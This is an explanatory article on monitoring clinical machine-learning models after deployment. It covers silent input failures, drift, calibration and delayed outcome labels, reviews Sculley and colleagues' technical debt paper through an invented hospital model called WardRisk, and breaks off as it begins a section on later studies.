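# Monitoring clinical machine-learning models after deployment: drift, latency, silent failure and the technical debt argument

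## How a hospital model runs and how it can fail unnoticed

A clinical machine-learning model is software that uses past patients' records to derive a rule linking measurements to an outcome, then applies that rule to new patients. The measurements may be blood results, vital signs or the pixels of a scan. The outcome may be sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), transfer to intensive care, or death. Most of these models draw on the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital software that holds patient charts.

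Developers test a model before a hospital uses it, but the hospital keeps changing afterwards as laboratories buy new tests, wards take different patients and IT staff rename database fields. Many deployed models are locked, meaning their parameters stay fixed until someone replaces them. Monitoring means tracking chosen measurements of a running system so that someone can act when a measurement leaves its agreed range. It takes staff time for as long as the model runs, and D. Sculley and colleagues argued in 2015 that machine-learning systems accumulate hidden maintenance costs.

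A running model can fail because the service is down or late, the inputs are wrong, or the model no longer fits its patients. Software engineers have long experience with outages. Wrong inputs and poor fit are harder to catch because a score still appears on the screen.

### From chart to score

WardRisk is a hypothetical hospital model with invented patients and numbers. Every hour it estimates each ward patient's chance of dying or moving to intensive care within 24 hours, and it pages the charge nurse when that chance reaches 15%. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto began using a similar real system, CHARTwatch, on its general medicine ward in 2020. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes it in detail.

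At 14:05 on a busy ward, a nurse counts a patient's breathing at 28 breaths a minute, well above normal. The number reaches the EHR at 14:40. Vital signs often carry both times, as Yan, Guo and colleagues (2025) note in *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, drawing on their work at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children. A developer who builds a model using the measurement time gives it values before the live system would have them. This kind of difference between the development data and the live feed is an infrastructure shift.

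People also mistype values. The data behind CHARTwatch included a body temperature of 6,932 °C and a breathing rate of 20,147. Its developers trimmed values below the 1st percentile or above the 99th, which were 34.8 and 38.3 °C for temperature. Trimming is sensible, but if code caps impossible values instead of discarding them, a temperature of 6,932 °C becomes 38.3 °C, which looks like a mild fever.

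The EHR stores the value in a named field, and the field's meaning can change while its name stays the same. During CHARTwatch's silent period, when it computed scores that clinicians did not act on, the hospital replaced its test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, with a more sensitive one. The team had to rewrite its code to rescale the new results.

A data feed or a scheduled copy then carries the value to the computer that runs the model. The model in *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* runs once each morning at Amsterdam's university hospital. *Implementation and prospective performance evaluation of an intraoperative duration prediction model* describes operating rooms in St. Louis where the system transferred data and made predictions every minute. Deployed systems that predict patient deterioration update at intervals ranging from immediately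 to every four hours, according to *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*.

If the feed stops, the last copy of the data is still available but can become stale, meaning that it was correct earlier but no longer describes the patient when the model computes the score. When an hourly extract fails, CHARTwatch can use one up to three hours old. If WardRisk followed that rule and its last good extract was at 14:00, its scores at 15:00, 16:00 and 17:00 would all leave out the breathing rate of 28.

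Code then turns the raw values into inputs, and the model computes a score from them. The arithmetic rarely fails, but the program may load the wrong version of the parameters, or the right version may date from a time when patients and treatments were different.

Finally, a screen or pager shows the result to a clinician, who may or may not act on it. Delivery can also lag at this step. CHARTwatch pages doctors as soon as it classifies a patient as high risk, but it emails the charge nurses, who assign staff by risk, only twice a day.

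Latency is the time between an event or request and the moment the score is available to its user, so it depends heavily on which starting point is used. CHARTwatch's hourly run takes a median of 151 seconds. If WardRisk takes as long, its 15:00 run delivers the page at about 15:03, which is 23 minutes after the nurse typed in the patient's breathing rate and 58 minutes after the patient was breathing at that rate. The run accounts for only about three of those 58 minutes, so a faster computer would save very little time.

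The page to the charge nurse is a clinical alert, which warns clinicians that a patient may be at risk. An operations alert warns the team running the model that the system is malfunctioning. CHARTwatch sends both, and its operations alert is an email to the project team whenever a script fails. Pou-Prom and colleagues counted 52.5 hours of downtime in 584 days, or 99.6% uptime. That is a good record, but uptime does not measure whether the inputs were right.

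### Why a plausible number still comes out

Ordinary software often stops with an error when an input it needs is missing. A prediction model on a ward usually has to keep running, because nobody measures everything on every patient every hour. Many algorithms require a complete set of values, as *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* explains, so developers write code that fills the gaps. CHARTwatch, for example, carries forward the last observed value, or inserts the mean if there is none.

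Suppose the laboratory renames its test for lactate, a substance that rises in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen, but WardRisk's code still searches for the old name. Searches often come back empty, so the code reports no error. For a new patient whose true lactate is 5.0, it fills in the average, 1.6. The risk score comes out at 8% instead of 19%, and the system doesn't page the nurse when it should.

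A silent failure is a fault that produces no error message, so wrong, stale or missing scores look normal to users. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) write in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* that production machine-learning systems fail "not with crashes, but through wrong decisions". In their review, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) likewise note that a system may stay available and return valid responses while its predictions get worse.

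Other software can also return wrong results without failing outright, but the mistakes are often easier to notice. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter for engineers who keep large services running, counts a success response with the wrong content as an error. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, from an open-source project for recording how software behaves, gives the example of a shop that is always online but does not always put the black shoes in the customer's cart. A shopper can see the wrong shoes, but a nurse cannot see that a prediction of 8% should have been 19%. Whatever happens to that patient is compatible with both numbers.

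Missing values in a chart are also informative. Staff tend to order a test when they expect an abnormal result, so its absence is mildly reassuring. CHARTwatch uses this by giving the model a marker for whether each value was measured and the number of hours since the last measurement. In a model built that way, the broken lactate search would probably lower the score twice, once through the average value and once through the marker, because a missing test normally means staff aren't worried about the patient. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* recommends estimating a missing value with a purpose-built model rather than inserting an overall mean. This gives a better estimate for the patient but doesn't make the broken search easier to notice.

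Gaps in the data are also too common to stand out. *Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model* reports that a Danish team found unexpectedly high missingness in key variables when it deployed an 84-variable leukaemia model. A fall in the number of pages is a weak clue too. CHARTwatch sent a median of two pages a day and none on 56 of its 584 days, so if a ward lost a feed for a day, staff could easily attribute the lack of pages to a quiet shift.

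### Monitoring and observability

WardRisk's team has a dashboard, and on Tuesday it shows that the share of patients above 15% has halved since Monday. Monitoring has worked here, in that a measurement someone chose in advance has left its range. But the graph doesn't show the cause. The lactate search may have broken, the sickest patients may have gone home, or someone may have released new code.

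Observability means recording enough about a running system (inputs, versions, timings, outputs) to find the cause of a problem nobody foresaw. With stored inputs, an engineer can look up the numbers behind Monday's and Tuesday's scores and find that every new patient from 02:00 onward has a lactate of exactly 1.6. The version records show that an update to the laboratory system went live at 01:50, while the model and its code stayed the same. Together, these records can lead the engineer to the renamed test, which the dashboard could not have done.

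Sources use "monitoring" and "observability" differently. OpenTelemetry ties observability to the question "Why is this happening?", while Google uses monitoring to cover both what is broken and why. In *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, Shankar and Parameswaran (2021) extend observability to detecting, diagnosing and reacting to faults.

The team could put input quality on the dashboard. The Hospital for Sick Children tracks the percentage of missing and out-of-range values for each input, which would catch the lactate fault if the values were counted before the code fills the gaps. A new fault may still be slow to show up. Yan and colleagues compute their measures of shift every night over the previous month, so a fault that began yesterday affects about a thirtieth of the data.

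One practitioner in *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), a study of how teams turn prototypes into running systems, kept records of "which data inputs produced which predictions" so that the team could investigate odd outputs later. The study also found that privacy and security requirements sometimes prevent teams from keeping such records, and in a hospital every stored input is part of a patient's chart.

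### When the model no longer fits its patients

Even when the service is up and every input is correct, the scores can be poor in two different ways.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the outcome higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) note that dividing every risk from an ovarian cancer model by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, even though women at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

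Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and how often the outcome occurs. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 10% risk, about 10 in 100 have the outcome. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk with nearly equal AUROCs, 0.771 and 0.776. At a threshold of 20%, the well-calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the other, which overestimated risk, selected 206.

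Drift is any change over time in the data a model is used on or in how inputs relate to outcomes. If X stands for the inputs and Y for the outcome, then P(X) is the distribution of the inputs, P(Y) is how common the outcome is, and P(Y given X) is the chance of the outcome for a patient with particular inputs.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y given X) stays the same. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, give the example of a model trained on elderly patients that a hospital then used on younger ones, with the same diagnostic logic. In practice, both distributions often change. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, describe a software update to mammography equipment that altered the images and tripled the recall rate of an unchanged AI system. The working group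 whose view they report, convened by the UK medicines regulator, classes this as covariate shift. Strictly, P(Y given X) changed as well, because the same pixel values no longer went with the same chance of cancer.

Prior probability shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X given Y) stays the same: patients with the disease look as they always did, but there are more or fewer of them. (The regulator's group calls this target drift, and Guan and colleagues call it label shift.) Their example is a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, running in one where 20% do. The same thing happens within a single hospital if an outbreak doubles the rate. Bayes' rule gives the size of the error:

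new odds = old odds × (0.20/0.80) ÷ (0.10/0.90) = old odds × 2.25

If the model gives a patient a 30% risk, the predicted odds are 0.43. Multiplying them by 2.25 gives true odds of 0.96, or a risk of about 49%. Multiplying every patient's odds by the same factor does not change the order of the patients, so the AUROC stays the same and a team that monitored only AUROC would miss the error.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y given X), the relation between inputs and outcome. As the arithmetic shows, a change in how common the disease is also changes that relation, so the categories of drift overlap. Concept drift is clearest when medical practice itself has changed. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, describe a hospital that adopts new guidelines for treating low blood pressure. After the change, the same medication history is associated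 with a different later blood pressure.

Rotalinti and colleagues and Feng and colleagues both warn that a drop in performance does not show which kind of drift is occurring. A shift in the inputs also does not prove that patients have changed. WardRisk's broken lactate search, for example, would appear as a change in P(X), with a spike at 1.6.

### Outcome labels that come late or never

A team needs outcome labels, the recorded facts it checks predictions against, to compute AUROC or calibration on live patients. WardRisk predicts 24 hours ahead, so its labels take at least that long, plus the time someone needs to document what happened. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, lists the usual lag for four deployed systems in one large healthcare organization: 24 to 72 hours for deterioration on the ward, 3 to 14 days for sepsis, 7 to 30 days for an imaging-based risk model, and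 two to eight weeks for a confirmed diagnosis.

Enough labels then have to accumulate to check calibration. Van Calster and colleagues' 2019 paper cites a rule of thumb that a precise calibration curve needs at least 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without. The CHARTwatch ward admits about 4,000 patients a year, so if one in twenty deteriorated (an assumed rate), collecting 200 cases would take a year.

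Feng and colleagues suggest shortening the wait for labels by using a surrogate outcome. For a model that predicts 30-day survival, they would check how well it predicts survival to day five. The surrogate only has to work as an early warning, since a false alarm does little harm. When labels are slow or need manual review, Yan and colleagues compare current inputs and predictions with those from development. This requires no labels, but it cannot confirm that the predictions are right.

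Some labels are unusable because the model's output changed the outcome. WardRisk sends a page at 15:03, a doctor starts treatment, and the next day the patient is still on the ward and recovering. The EHR records no deterioration, just as it would after a false alarm.

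## The technical debt argument of Sculley and colleagues

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley and colleagues, 2015), a paper from Google, gives the best-known explanation of why machine-learning systems cost more to maintain than teams expect. It treats the upkeep as a debt that teams run up without noticing.

### From Cunningham's loan to Google's credit card

The programmer Ward Cunningham came up with the debt metaphor while working on WyCash, a program for managing investment portfolios. According to his list *Papers, Talks and Position Statements*, he introduced it in a report on WyCash at the 1992 OOPSLA programming conference. In a video transcribed on the subtitling site Amara, he recalls that he wanted to explain to his boss why the team kept reworking its code. Since the software was financial, he compared an early release to a loan. The team gets something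 sooner, then pays interest by working more slowly until it rewrites the program to reflect what it has learned.

The software author Martin Fowler gives an example in *Technical Debt* (2019). Adding a feature would take four days if the code were tidy, but it takes six because the code is confusing. The two extra days are the interest, and the five days it would take to tidy the code are the principal. Tidying first isn't worth it for one feature, since the total would be nine days instead of six. It is worth it for three similar features, which would take 17 days instead of 18.

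Cunningham objects to people who use the metaphor to excuse careless work. "I am never in favor of writing code poorly", he says in the video. He used "borrowing" to mean releasing software that reflects a partial understanding of the problem, in code clean enough to rewrite later.

Google engineers first applied the idea of technical debt to machine learning at a 2014 workshop of NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference. In *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt*, Sculley, Davydov and colleagues (2014) wrote that it is "remarkably easy" to incur massive maintenance costs. In the longer 2015 version, they wrote that this is common, but they gave no count of how often it happens.

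### The premises

Sculley and colleagues begin with what they consider a widespread pattern, in which machine-learning systems are relatively fast and cheap to develop and deploy but difficult and expensive to maintain. The claim about development and deployment is doubtful in hospitals. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* reports that an innovation group spent over two years working with partners across one health system before it launched its sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, in November 2018. Their argument still holds, because it depends on maintenance being expensive, and cheap development only explains why people are surprised by the later expense.

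Sculley and colleagues also argue that machine-learning systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary software, and extra ones because their behavior depends partly on data. WardRisk, for example, learned the weight it gives to lactate from past patients' data, so a change in the data can alter what the system does even when the code stays the same.

These extra problems are in the system as a whole, where code tools don't find them. A compiler, which turns source code into a program the computer can run, can stop with an error when one piece of code refers to another that no longer exists. No such error appeared when the laboratory renamed WardRisk's lactate test. Tools that trace data in this way existed in 2015, but Sculley and colleagues describe them as far less common than tools for code.

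Sculley and colleagues argue that technical debt "compounds silently" because nobody sees it, meaning that each shortcut also makes later changes harder. Teams therefore have to reduce it deliberately. The usual methods, such as better tests and deleting unused code, help with ordinary debt but are not enough at the system level. Sculley and colleagues call for a specific commitment and a change in team culture, so that teams value removing an input or simplifying a pipeline as much as a gain in accuracy.

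Whether the premises hold depends largely on the mechanisms behind them. Each WardRisk example below is invented and adapts an example or general claim in the paper to a hospital.

### Changing anything changes everything

A model learns the weights of its inputs together, so each weight depends on the others. Sculley and colleagues call this entanglement and summarize it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the values of one input shift, or a developer adds or removes an input, retraining can alter the weights of all the others. The principle also applies to the learning algorithm's settings and the choice of training data.

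Suppose WardRisk's developers add an input that records whether a nurse has called the rapid-response team, the staff who come to a deteriorating patient. Nurses often call because a patient is breathing fast, so the new input carries some of the same information as breathing rate, and when the developers retrain the model, the weight on breathing rate halves. A year later the hospital changes its phone system and the calls are no longer recorded. WardRisk now performs worse than it did before the developers added the input, because breathing rate still has only half its old weight.

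One remedy in the paper is an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several separate models. Ensembles often work well because the models make unrelated errors, so improving one model can make a hospital's combined predictions worse if its errors become more like those of the others. For example, if two models each miss the true risk by about 10 percentage points in unrelated ways, their average misses by about 7. If a new version of one model misses by only 9, but mostly on the same patients as the other (a correlation of 0.8), the average misses by about 9.

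Sculley and colleagues also suggest looking for changes in predictions as they occur, including within subgroups. In 2014 they also suggested regularization, which penalizes complicated models during training. The blog post *Machine Learning* (2016) quotes their warning that regularization may add more technical debt than it removes.

A correction cascade starts when a team has a model for one problem and needs one for a slightly different problem. The quick solution is a small second model that adjusts the first one's output. For example, patients recovering from hip surgery might have fast heart rates for harmless reasons, so that WardRisk gives them 16% when their true risk is 8%. The orthopaedic ward gets a correction model that halves the score. If the developers later update WardRisk to account for surgery, it would correctly give these patients 8%, and the correction model would then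 halve that to 4%.

The team may now decide to leave WardRisk alone because any improvement does damage elsewhere. Sculley and colleagues call this an improvement deadlock, and it gets worse if another unit has built its own correction on top of the orthopaedic one. They recommend giving the original model inputs that distinguish the cases, such as the type of ward, or accepting the extra work of a separate model. In *Nitpicking Machine Learning Technical Debt*, an engineer's critique of the paper, McAteer (2020) adds that teams that already have a cascade should retrain the later models, in order, whenever an earlier one changes.

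Undeclared consumers are systems that use a model's output without the knowledge of the model's owners. WardRisk writes its scores to a database, where the bed managers find them and start counting patients who score above 20% to estimate how many intensive care beds they will need. When WardRisk's team fixes an overestimate, the scores fall and so does the bed managers' forecast, although the patients are just as sick. Sculley and colleagues advise access restrictions or strict service agreements, since engineers under deadline pressure will use the most convenient signal.

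### Inputs that other people control

Models often take inputs from systems that other people own and can change at any time. Sculley and colleagues call these inputs unstable data dependencies, and they point out that even improving one can do harm, because a model trained on an input that was always slightly wrong will have learned to allow for the error.

For example, suppose a ward's thermometers read 0.4 °C too low when WardRisk's developers collected their data. When the equipment department recalibrates them, every recorded temperature rises by 0.4 °C overnight, and WardRisk treats the unchanged patients as if many had a slight fever. CHARTwatch's team had to adjust for a real change of this kind, a new troponin test.

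The usual protection is to keep a frozen, versioned copy of the input and switch to a new version only after checking it. The copy can go stale, and someone has to maintain several versions. A hospital can do this with a table that groups drug codes into categories, but not with a laboratory analyser it has already thrown away.

Underutilized data dependencies are inputs that add little accuracy but can still break the model. In the paper's example, a company changes its product numbering and keeps both the old and new numbers in its system. New products have only a new number, while the model still relies on the old numbers for some products. A year later somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model breaks. WardRisk could have the same problem with ward codes after two hospitals merge.

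Such inputs get into a model in several ways. Some were useful until newer inputs made them redundant. Others were tested and added as a group to meet a deadline. Researchers also add inputs for tiny gains in accuracy. Finally, when two inputs are correlated but only one is causal, the learning method may give weight to both or choose the non-causal one. For example, if WardRisk relies on whether a doctor ordered a blood gas test, which usually means the patient is short of breath, its scores will jump when the hospital makes the test routine for everyone.

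Sculley and colleagues recommend regularly leaving out each input in turn and evaluating the model without it to find the redundant ones. For the Danish leukaemia model with 84 variables, that would mean 84 evaluations per review. The results need careful interpretation because, if an old and a new ward code carry the same information, removing only one doesn't affect the model's performance, but removing both may reduce it a lot.

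The paper also describes a Google tool in which engineers annotate each data source and input, so that automatic checks can trace everything a model depends on. The authors reported in the 2014 version that the tool regularly let one team delete thousands of lines of code per quarter. McAteer finds that this part has aged well, because by 2020 many tools could track data versions and dependencies.

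### The code around the model

Sculley and colleagues write that a mature machine-learning system might be at most 5% learning code and at least 95% glue code, which moves data into and out of general-purpose packages. The figures are an illustration, and the paper cites no measurement for them. Stanford's *DEPLOYR*, a framework for putting researchers' models into the hospital record system, is an example of what else a system has to do. It has to trigger the model, retrieve the data, compute the prediction, display it and monitor the results, and only the computing step runs the model itself.

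Glue code ties a system to the peculiarities of one package, which makes it difficult to try an alternative. Sculley and colleagues recommend wrapping each package in a common interface. Hospital staff sometimes do the work of glue code by hand. In *Evaluating Fiscal Credibility Through the Lens of Durability*, users of AI that drafts clinical notes complained that its output didn't fit the hospital's templates, so they had to copy each section across.

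A pipeline jungle is glue code that has grown up around data preparation. WardRisk's team might begin with one script that fetches laboratory results. Over three years they add a second that joins in vital signs, a third that removes duplicates, and a nightly file that both new scripts read. Each addition was sensible, but finding out why a lactate value is missing now means tracing it through all of them. Sculley and colleagues think the only cure is to redesign data collection as a whole. They also suspect that the problem arises partly because researchers and engineers often work separately, and they recommend putting both on the same team.

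Teams also test new methods by adding branches to the live code and often leave them there afterwards. Each branch takes little work to add but doubles the number of possible combinations, so ten on/off branches produce 1,024, too many to test properly. This is the paper's clearest example of compounding debt. The paper cites Knight Capital as a warning, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code.

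Configuration debt builds up in the settings, such as which inputs to use, which data to exclude and how to process the rest. In typical examples from Sculley and colleagues, one input has wrong values for four days in September, another has no data before 7 October, and a third doesn't exist in the live system and needs a substitute. WardRisk's settings might have to exclude a week of faulty lactate readings and rescale every troponin result from before the new test. If a developer leaves out one of these lines when copying the settings file, the model will train on the wrong data without raising an error.

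Sculley and colleagues argue that settings should be easy to write as a small change from the previous version and hard to get wrong by hand. Developers should be able to see how two models' settings differ, verify basic facts such as the number of inputs, and find settings that nothing uses. Every change should go through code review and be stored in a repository. McAteer considers configuration debt the easiest kind to fix.

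Fixed thresholds go wrong when the model behind them changes. Suppose the first version of WardRisk overestimates risk, giving patients with a true risk of 10% a score of 15%. The developers then release a retrained version that estimates risk accurately, but leave the paging threshold at 15%. Patients whose true risk is between 10% and 15% no longer trigger a page, though nobody intended that change. Sculley and colleagues suggest learning thresholds from held-out data, which isn't used for training. A hospital would also have to consider how many pages its nurses can answer, which past patients' records don't show.

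The remaining categories get only a few lines each in the paper:

- Abstraction debt is the lack of standard building blocks for machine learning that would compare with the relational database. The authors also list "smells", or signs of trouble, such as using several programming languages, relying on prototypes, and storing everything as plain numbers. A bare 0.15 in WardRisk's code could be a risk, a weight or a threshold.
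- Data testing debt comes from testing code but not the data that partly replaces it.
- Reproducibility debt makes it hard to rerun an experiment and get the same result.
- Process management debt appears when an organization runs dozens or hundreds of models and has to update them all safely.
- Cultural debt comes from a hard line between research and engineering.

### Models that influence their own data

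A direct feedback loop exists when a model affects which data it will later learn from. If WardRisk's scores decided who got a lactate test, the next version would learn about lactate only from patients the current version had scored as high-risk, and mistakes about the others might never be found. Some randomization helps, such as also testing a small random share of low-scoring patients, and so does keeping some data free of the model's influence. Sculley and colleagues use the term "analysis debt" for the difficulty of predicting, before release, how such a system will behave.

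Hidden feedback loops connect separate systems through the outside world. If one system chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews, a change to either alters what users click on, and so what both systems learn. The 2014 example was a module that set the font size of headlines by their predicted click rate. Because larger headlines attract more clicks, the module could keep enlarging them indefinitely.

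A high WardRisk score might lead nurses to measure a patient's vital signs every hour. A separate sepsis model that treats frequent measurement as a sign of concern then raises its own score, and staff see two warnings that appear to confirm each other. Treatment also changes the outcomes in the next version's training data.

### What the paper recommends monitoring

Tests before release are not enough when the world keeps changing, so Sculley and colleagues consider live monitoring with automated response critical to long-term reliability. They admit that it isn't obvious what to monitor and offer three starting points.

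Prediction bias is the difference between what a model predicts overall and what happens. In a working system, the distribution of predicted labels should usually equal the distribution of observed labels. Suppose WardRisk scores 1,000 patients once each, about three months of admissions on a ward like CHARTwatch's, and 50 of them deteriorate. The table shows the sum of the predicted risks in each group, which is the number of deteriorations each model predicts.

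| | 200 patients breathing fast | 800 other patients | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed deteriorations | 34 | 16 | 50 |
| WardRisk working properly | 34 | 16 | 50 |
| WardRisk with the lactate search broken | 20 | 16 | 36 |
| A model that gives everyone 5% | 10 | 40 | 50 |

The broken version predicts 36 deteriorations when 50 occurred. The gap is about 2.4 standard deviations, which would rarely happen by chance. The check would also reveal the doubled sepsis rate from the earlier example, which AUROC missed, because the model would predict half as many cases as doctors found.

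The last row shows a weakness that Sculley and colleagues point out. A model that ignores its inputs and always predicts the average has no prediction bias. Its AUROC is 0.5, and at a threshold of 15% it would never page anyone. To locate faults, Sculley and colleagues recommend comparing predictions with outcomes separately for different groups. This comparison also exposes the model, because it predicts 10 deteriorations among the fast-breathing patients and 34 occurred.

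On a ward, late labels slow this check down, and when staff respond to a page and prevent a deterioration, even a good model appears to overestimate risk. Many teams also have no calibration baseline. In *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 56 prediction models in clinical use and found that developers had assessed calibration during development and internal validation for only 32% of them.

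Action limits cap how often a system may act, for example how many bids it places or how many messages it marks as spam. They should be high enough to avoid false alarms. When a system reaches its limit, it should automatically alert operations staff so that someone intervenes or investigates. On a ward like CHARTwatch's, with a median of two pages a day, the limit might be ten pages a day.

A cap detects only an excess of pages, so it would miss the broken lactate search, which produces too few. CHARTwatch sent no pages on about one day in ten, so an operations alert after every such day would often be false. If days were independent, any given three-day run would have no pages only about once in 1,000. A team could therefore also set an alert for three consecutive days without pages, though it would take that long to notice the fault.

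Sculley and colleagues want teams to thoroughly monitor and test upstream producers, the systems that supply the model's data, and to hold them to a service level objective that takes the model's needs into account. A service level objective is a numerical target for a service, such as delivering 99% of laboratory results within 20 minutes. Any upstream operations alert must reach the machine-learning system's control plane, the part that manages how the system runs. If the model's own service misses its targets, the team should tell everyone who uses its output. WardRisk's team can only tell the users it knows about, so undeclared consumers would keep trusting the scores.

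The last recommendation of Sculley and colleagues is automated response. They consider it fragile to rely on people to answer operations alerts when time matters, and think systems that respond without human intervention are often well worth building. CHARTwatch's fallback to an older extract is a modest example. Choosing the right automatic action is harder on a ward than in online advertising. If WardRisk switches itself off when lactate data disappear, it prevents misleading scores but also stops pages about the other patients. A reasonable compromise would be to keep scoring and mark the scores as incomplete.

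### How strong the evidence is

Sculley and colleagues report no measurements of maintenance cost. They write from experience at Google, with phrases such as "we have found", and thank colleagues for "accumulated folk wisdom". McAteer, who has also worked at Google, calls the paper an opinion piece meant to attract attention, but he reports seeing the same mistakes at companies of every size. The nearest thing to data is a clean-up, mentioned in the 2014 version, that removed tens of thousands of lines of unused experimental code from one important system. They do not say how much time anyone had lost to those lines.

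This kind of evidence can show that a failure is possible and explain how it happens, but it can't show how common such failures are or whether a machine-learning system costs more to maintain than other software of the same size. Studies of other software teams are relevant to those questions.

Sculley and colleagues concede that technical debt is a useful metaphor but not a strict metric. A team's speed doesn't prove that its debt is low, they add, because the full effects appear only over time. This is reasonable, but it makes the thesis hard to refute, because a slow team seems to confirm it and a fast team may not have felt the effects yet. They suggest asking questions instead, such as how quickly new staff become productive, whether improving one model makes others worse, and what the full chain of data dependencies is. For WardRisk, answering the last question would at least produce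 a list of every system whose owners should warn the team before changing anything.

Other writers also distrust measuring technical debt with a single number. In *On Exactitude in Technical Debt*, the software consultant Kevlin Henney (2020) calls it a category error to convert the metaphor into money. He argues that tools that do so usually estimate the cost of repair, whereas the metaphor concerns the cost of living with the problem. In *Reframing Technical Debt*, Avgeriou, Ozkaya and colleagues (2025), a group of researchers and practitioners who met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, likewise advise against using one metric for all purposes.

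### When the model is locked

Many of the paper's examples assume a model that keeps learning. Sculley and colleagues write that entanglement applies whether a team retrains the model in batches or lets it adapt continuously, which leaves out a model that stays fixed. Fixed models were the norm in medicine in December 2024, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on changes to AI medical devices. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reported then that the AI devices on the market were locked.

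The FDA's guidance allows manufacturers to agree changes in advance, and the makers of Fibresolve, a system for diagnosing lung fibrosis, have used such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that they could retrain the locked device without a new application if it met the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity. A clinical model may therefore stay fixed for long periods between occasional replacements, and the mechanisms affect it differently while it is fixed and when it is replaced.

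| Mechanism | While the model is locked | When the team replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Entanglement | Weights stay fixed, but a shift in one input still distorts scores | Any weight may change |
| Correction cascades | Stable | Corrections may apply twice |
| Undeclared consumers | Affected only if scores drift | Their rules may stop working |
| Unstable inputs | Full effect, with no retraining to adapt | Training data mixes old and new versions |
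| Underutilized inputs | Full effect if a feed ends | A chance to remove them |
| Glue code and pipelines | Work whenever a connected system changes | Work for the team as well |
| Configuration | Few edits, so few new mistakes | Every past exception matters again |
| Fixed thresholds | Fit the model, but perhaps not today's patients | Need setting again |
| Feedback loops | Only through inputs, such as more frequent measurement | Training data reflects the old model's influence |

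Locking a model postpones much of the trouble, but it makes unstable inputs a bigger problem. A model retrained every week would adapt to the recalibrated thermometers within weeks or months. WardRisk, being locked, would keep registering mild fevers until somebody found the cause.

### Whether "debt" is the right word

Borrowers know that they are borrowing, but nobody at WardRisk's hospital chose to have the laboratory rename a test, so it is odd to call the resulting work the repayment of a loan. Software engineers were arguing about this well before the metaphor was applied to machine learning. Fowler (2009) reports in *Technical Debt Quadrant* that one side wanted to keep the term for considered decisions that bring an early benefit, which would exclude a mess made through ignorance. Fowler thought the real question was whether the metaphor helped people to think and to talk with managers.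 He accepted inadvertent debt, including the kind that good teams discover when they learn too late what the design should have been, though he admitted that he knew of no financial parallel for that kind.

Definitions of technical debt differ. The renamed test would fit the consultant Steve McConnell's category of unintentional debt, which includes debt caused by changes in the environment, according to *Systematic literature review on forecasting and prediction of technical debt evolution* (2024). Avgeriou and colleagues use a narrower definition, which covers design choices that are convenient now but make future changes costlier, with effects limited to internal qualities such as how easily developers can maintain the code. Under that definition, the tangled scripts that delay the repair count as debt, but the display of a patient's risk as 8% instead of 19% does not.

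*Strategic Technical Debt* (Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari, 2026), a theoretical paper on start-ups, distinguishes debt from waste in a way that fits hospitals well. It defines debt as a liability from a past decision that may or may not fall due, and waste as a running cost that arises in every period and that nobody chose. It also describes "toxic" debt, a deliberate shortcut that does harm for as long as it stays in place. The paper's test is whether any of the cost would still arise if the project ended tomorrow.

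WardRisk has all three. The pipeline jungle is ordinary debt, since it causes extra work only if someone needs to change the scripts. Watching for renamed tests is a running cost. The code that fills missing lactate values with 1.6 is toxic, because the developers chose it for convenience and it can hide a sick patient on any day the model runs.

Fowler points out that financial interest grows with time, while bad code causes extra work only when a programmer works on it. Wiese (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management*, concludes that debt in a system nobody will change again is no problem. This doesn't hold for a locked clinical model, whose scores may become less accurate as patients, tests and treatments change, even if nobody touches its code for years. In this respect, its debt is more like a bank loan than the debt Cunningham originally described.

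The difference matters most for budgeting, because "debt" suggests a sum that can be paid off. A hospital can rewrite WardRisk's scripts once, but it can't deal in advance with the next test that the laboratory renames, so it has to budget staff time for such changes every year.

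## Studies of technical debt and monitoring in machine-learning software

In *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), Google engineers, including Sculley, turned the 2015 paper's advice into a checklist that teams could score. It lists 28 tests, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. One monitoring test checks whether the team is notified when an upstream system changes, and another checks whether inputs have the same values in live use as in training. A test earns half a point if someone runs it by hand and documents it, and a full point if it runs automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals, so the maximum is 7.

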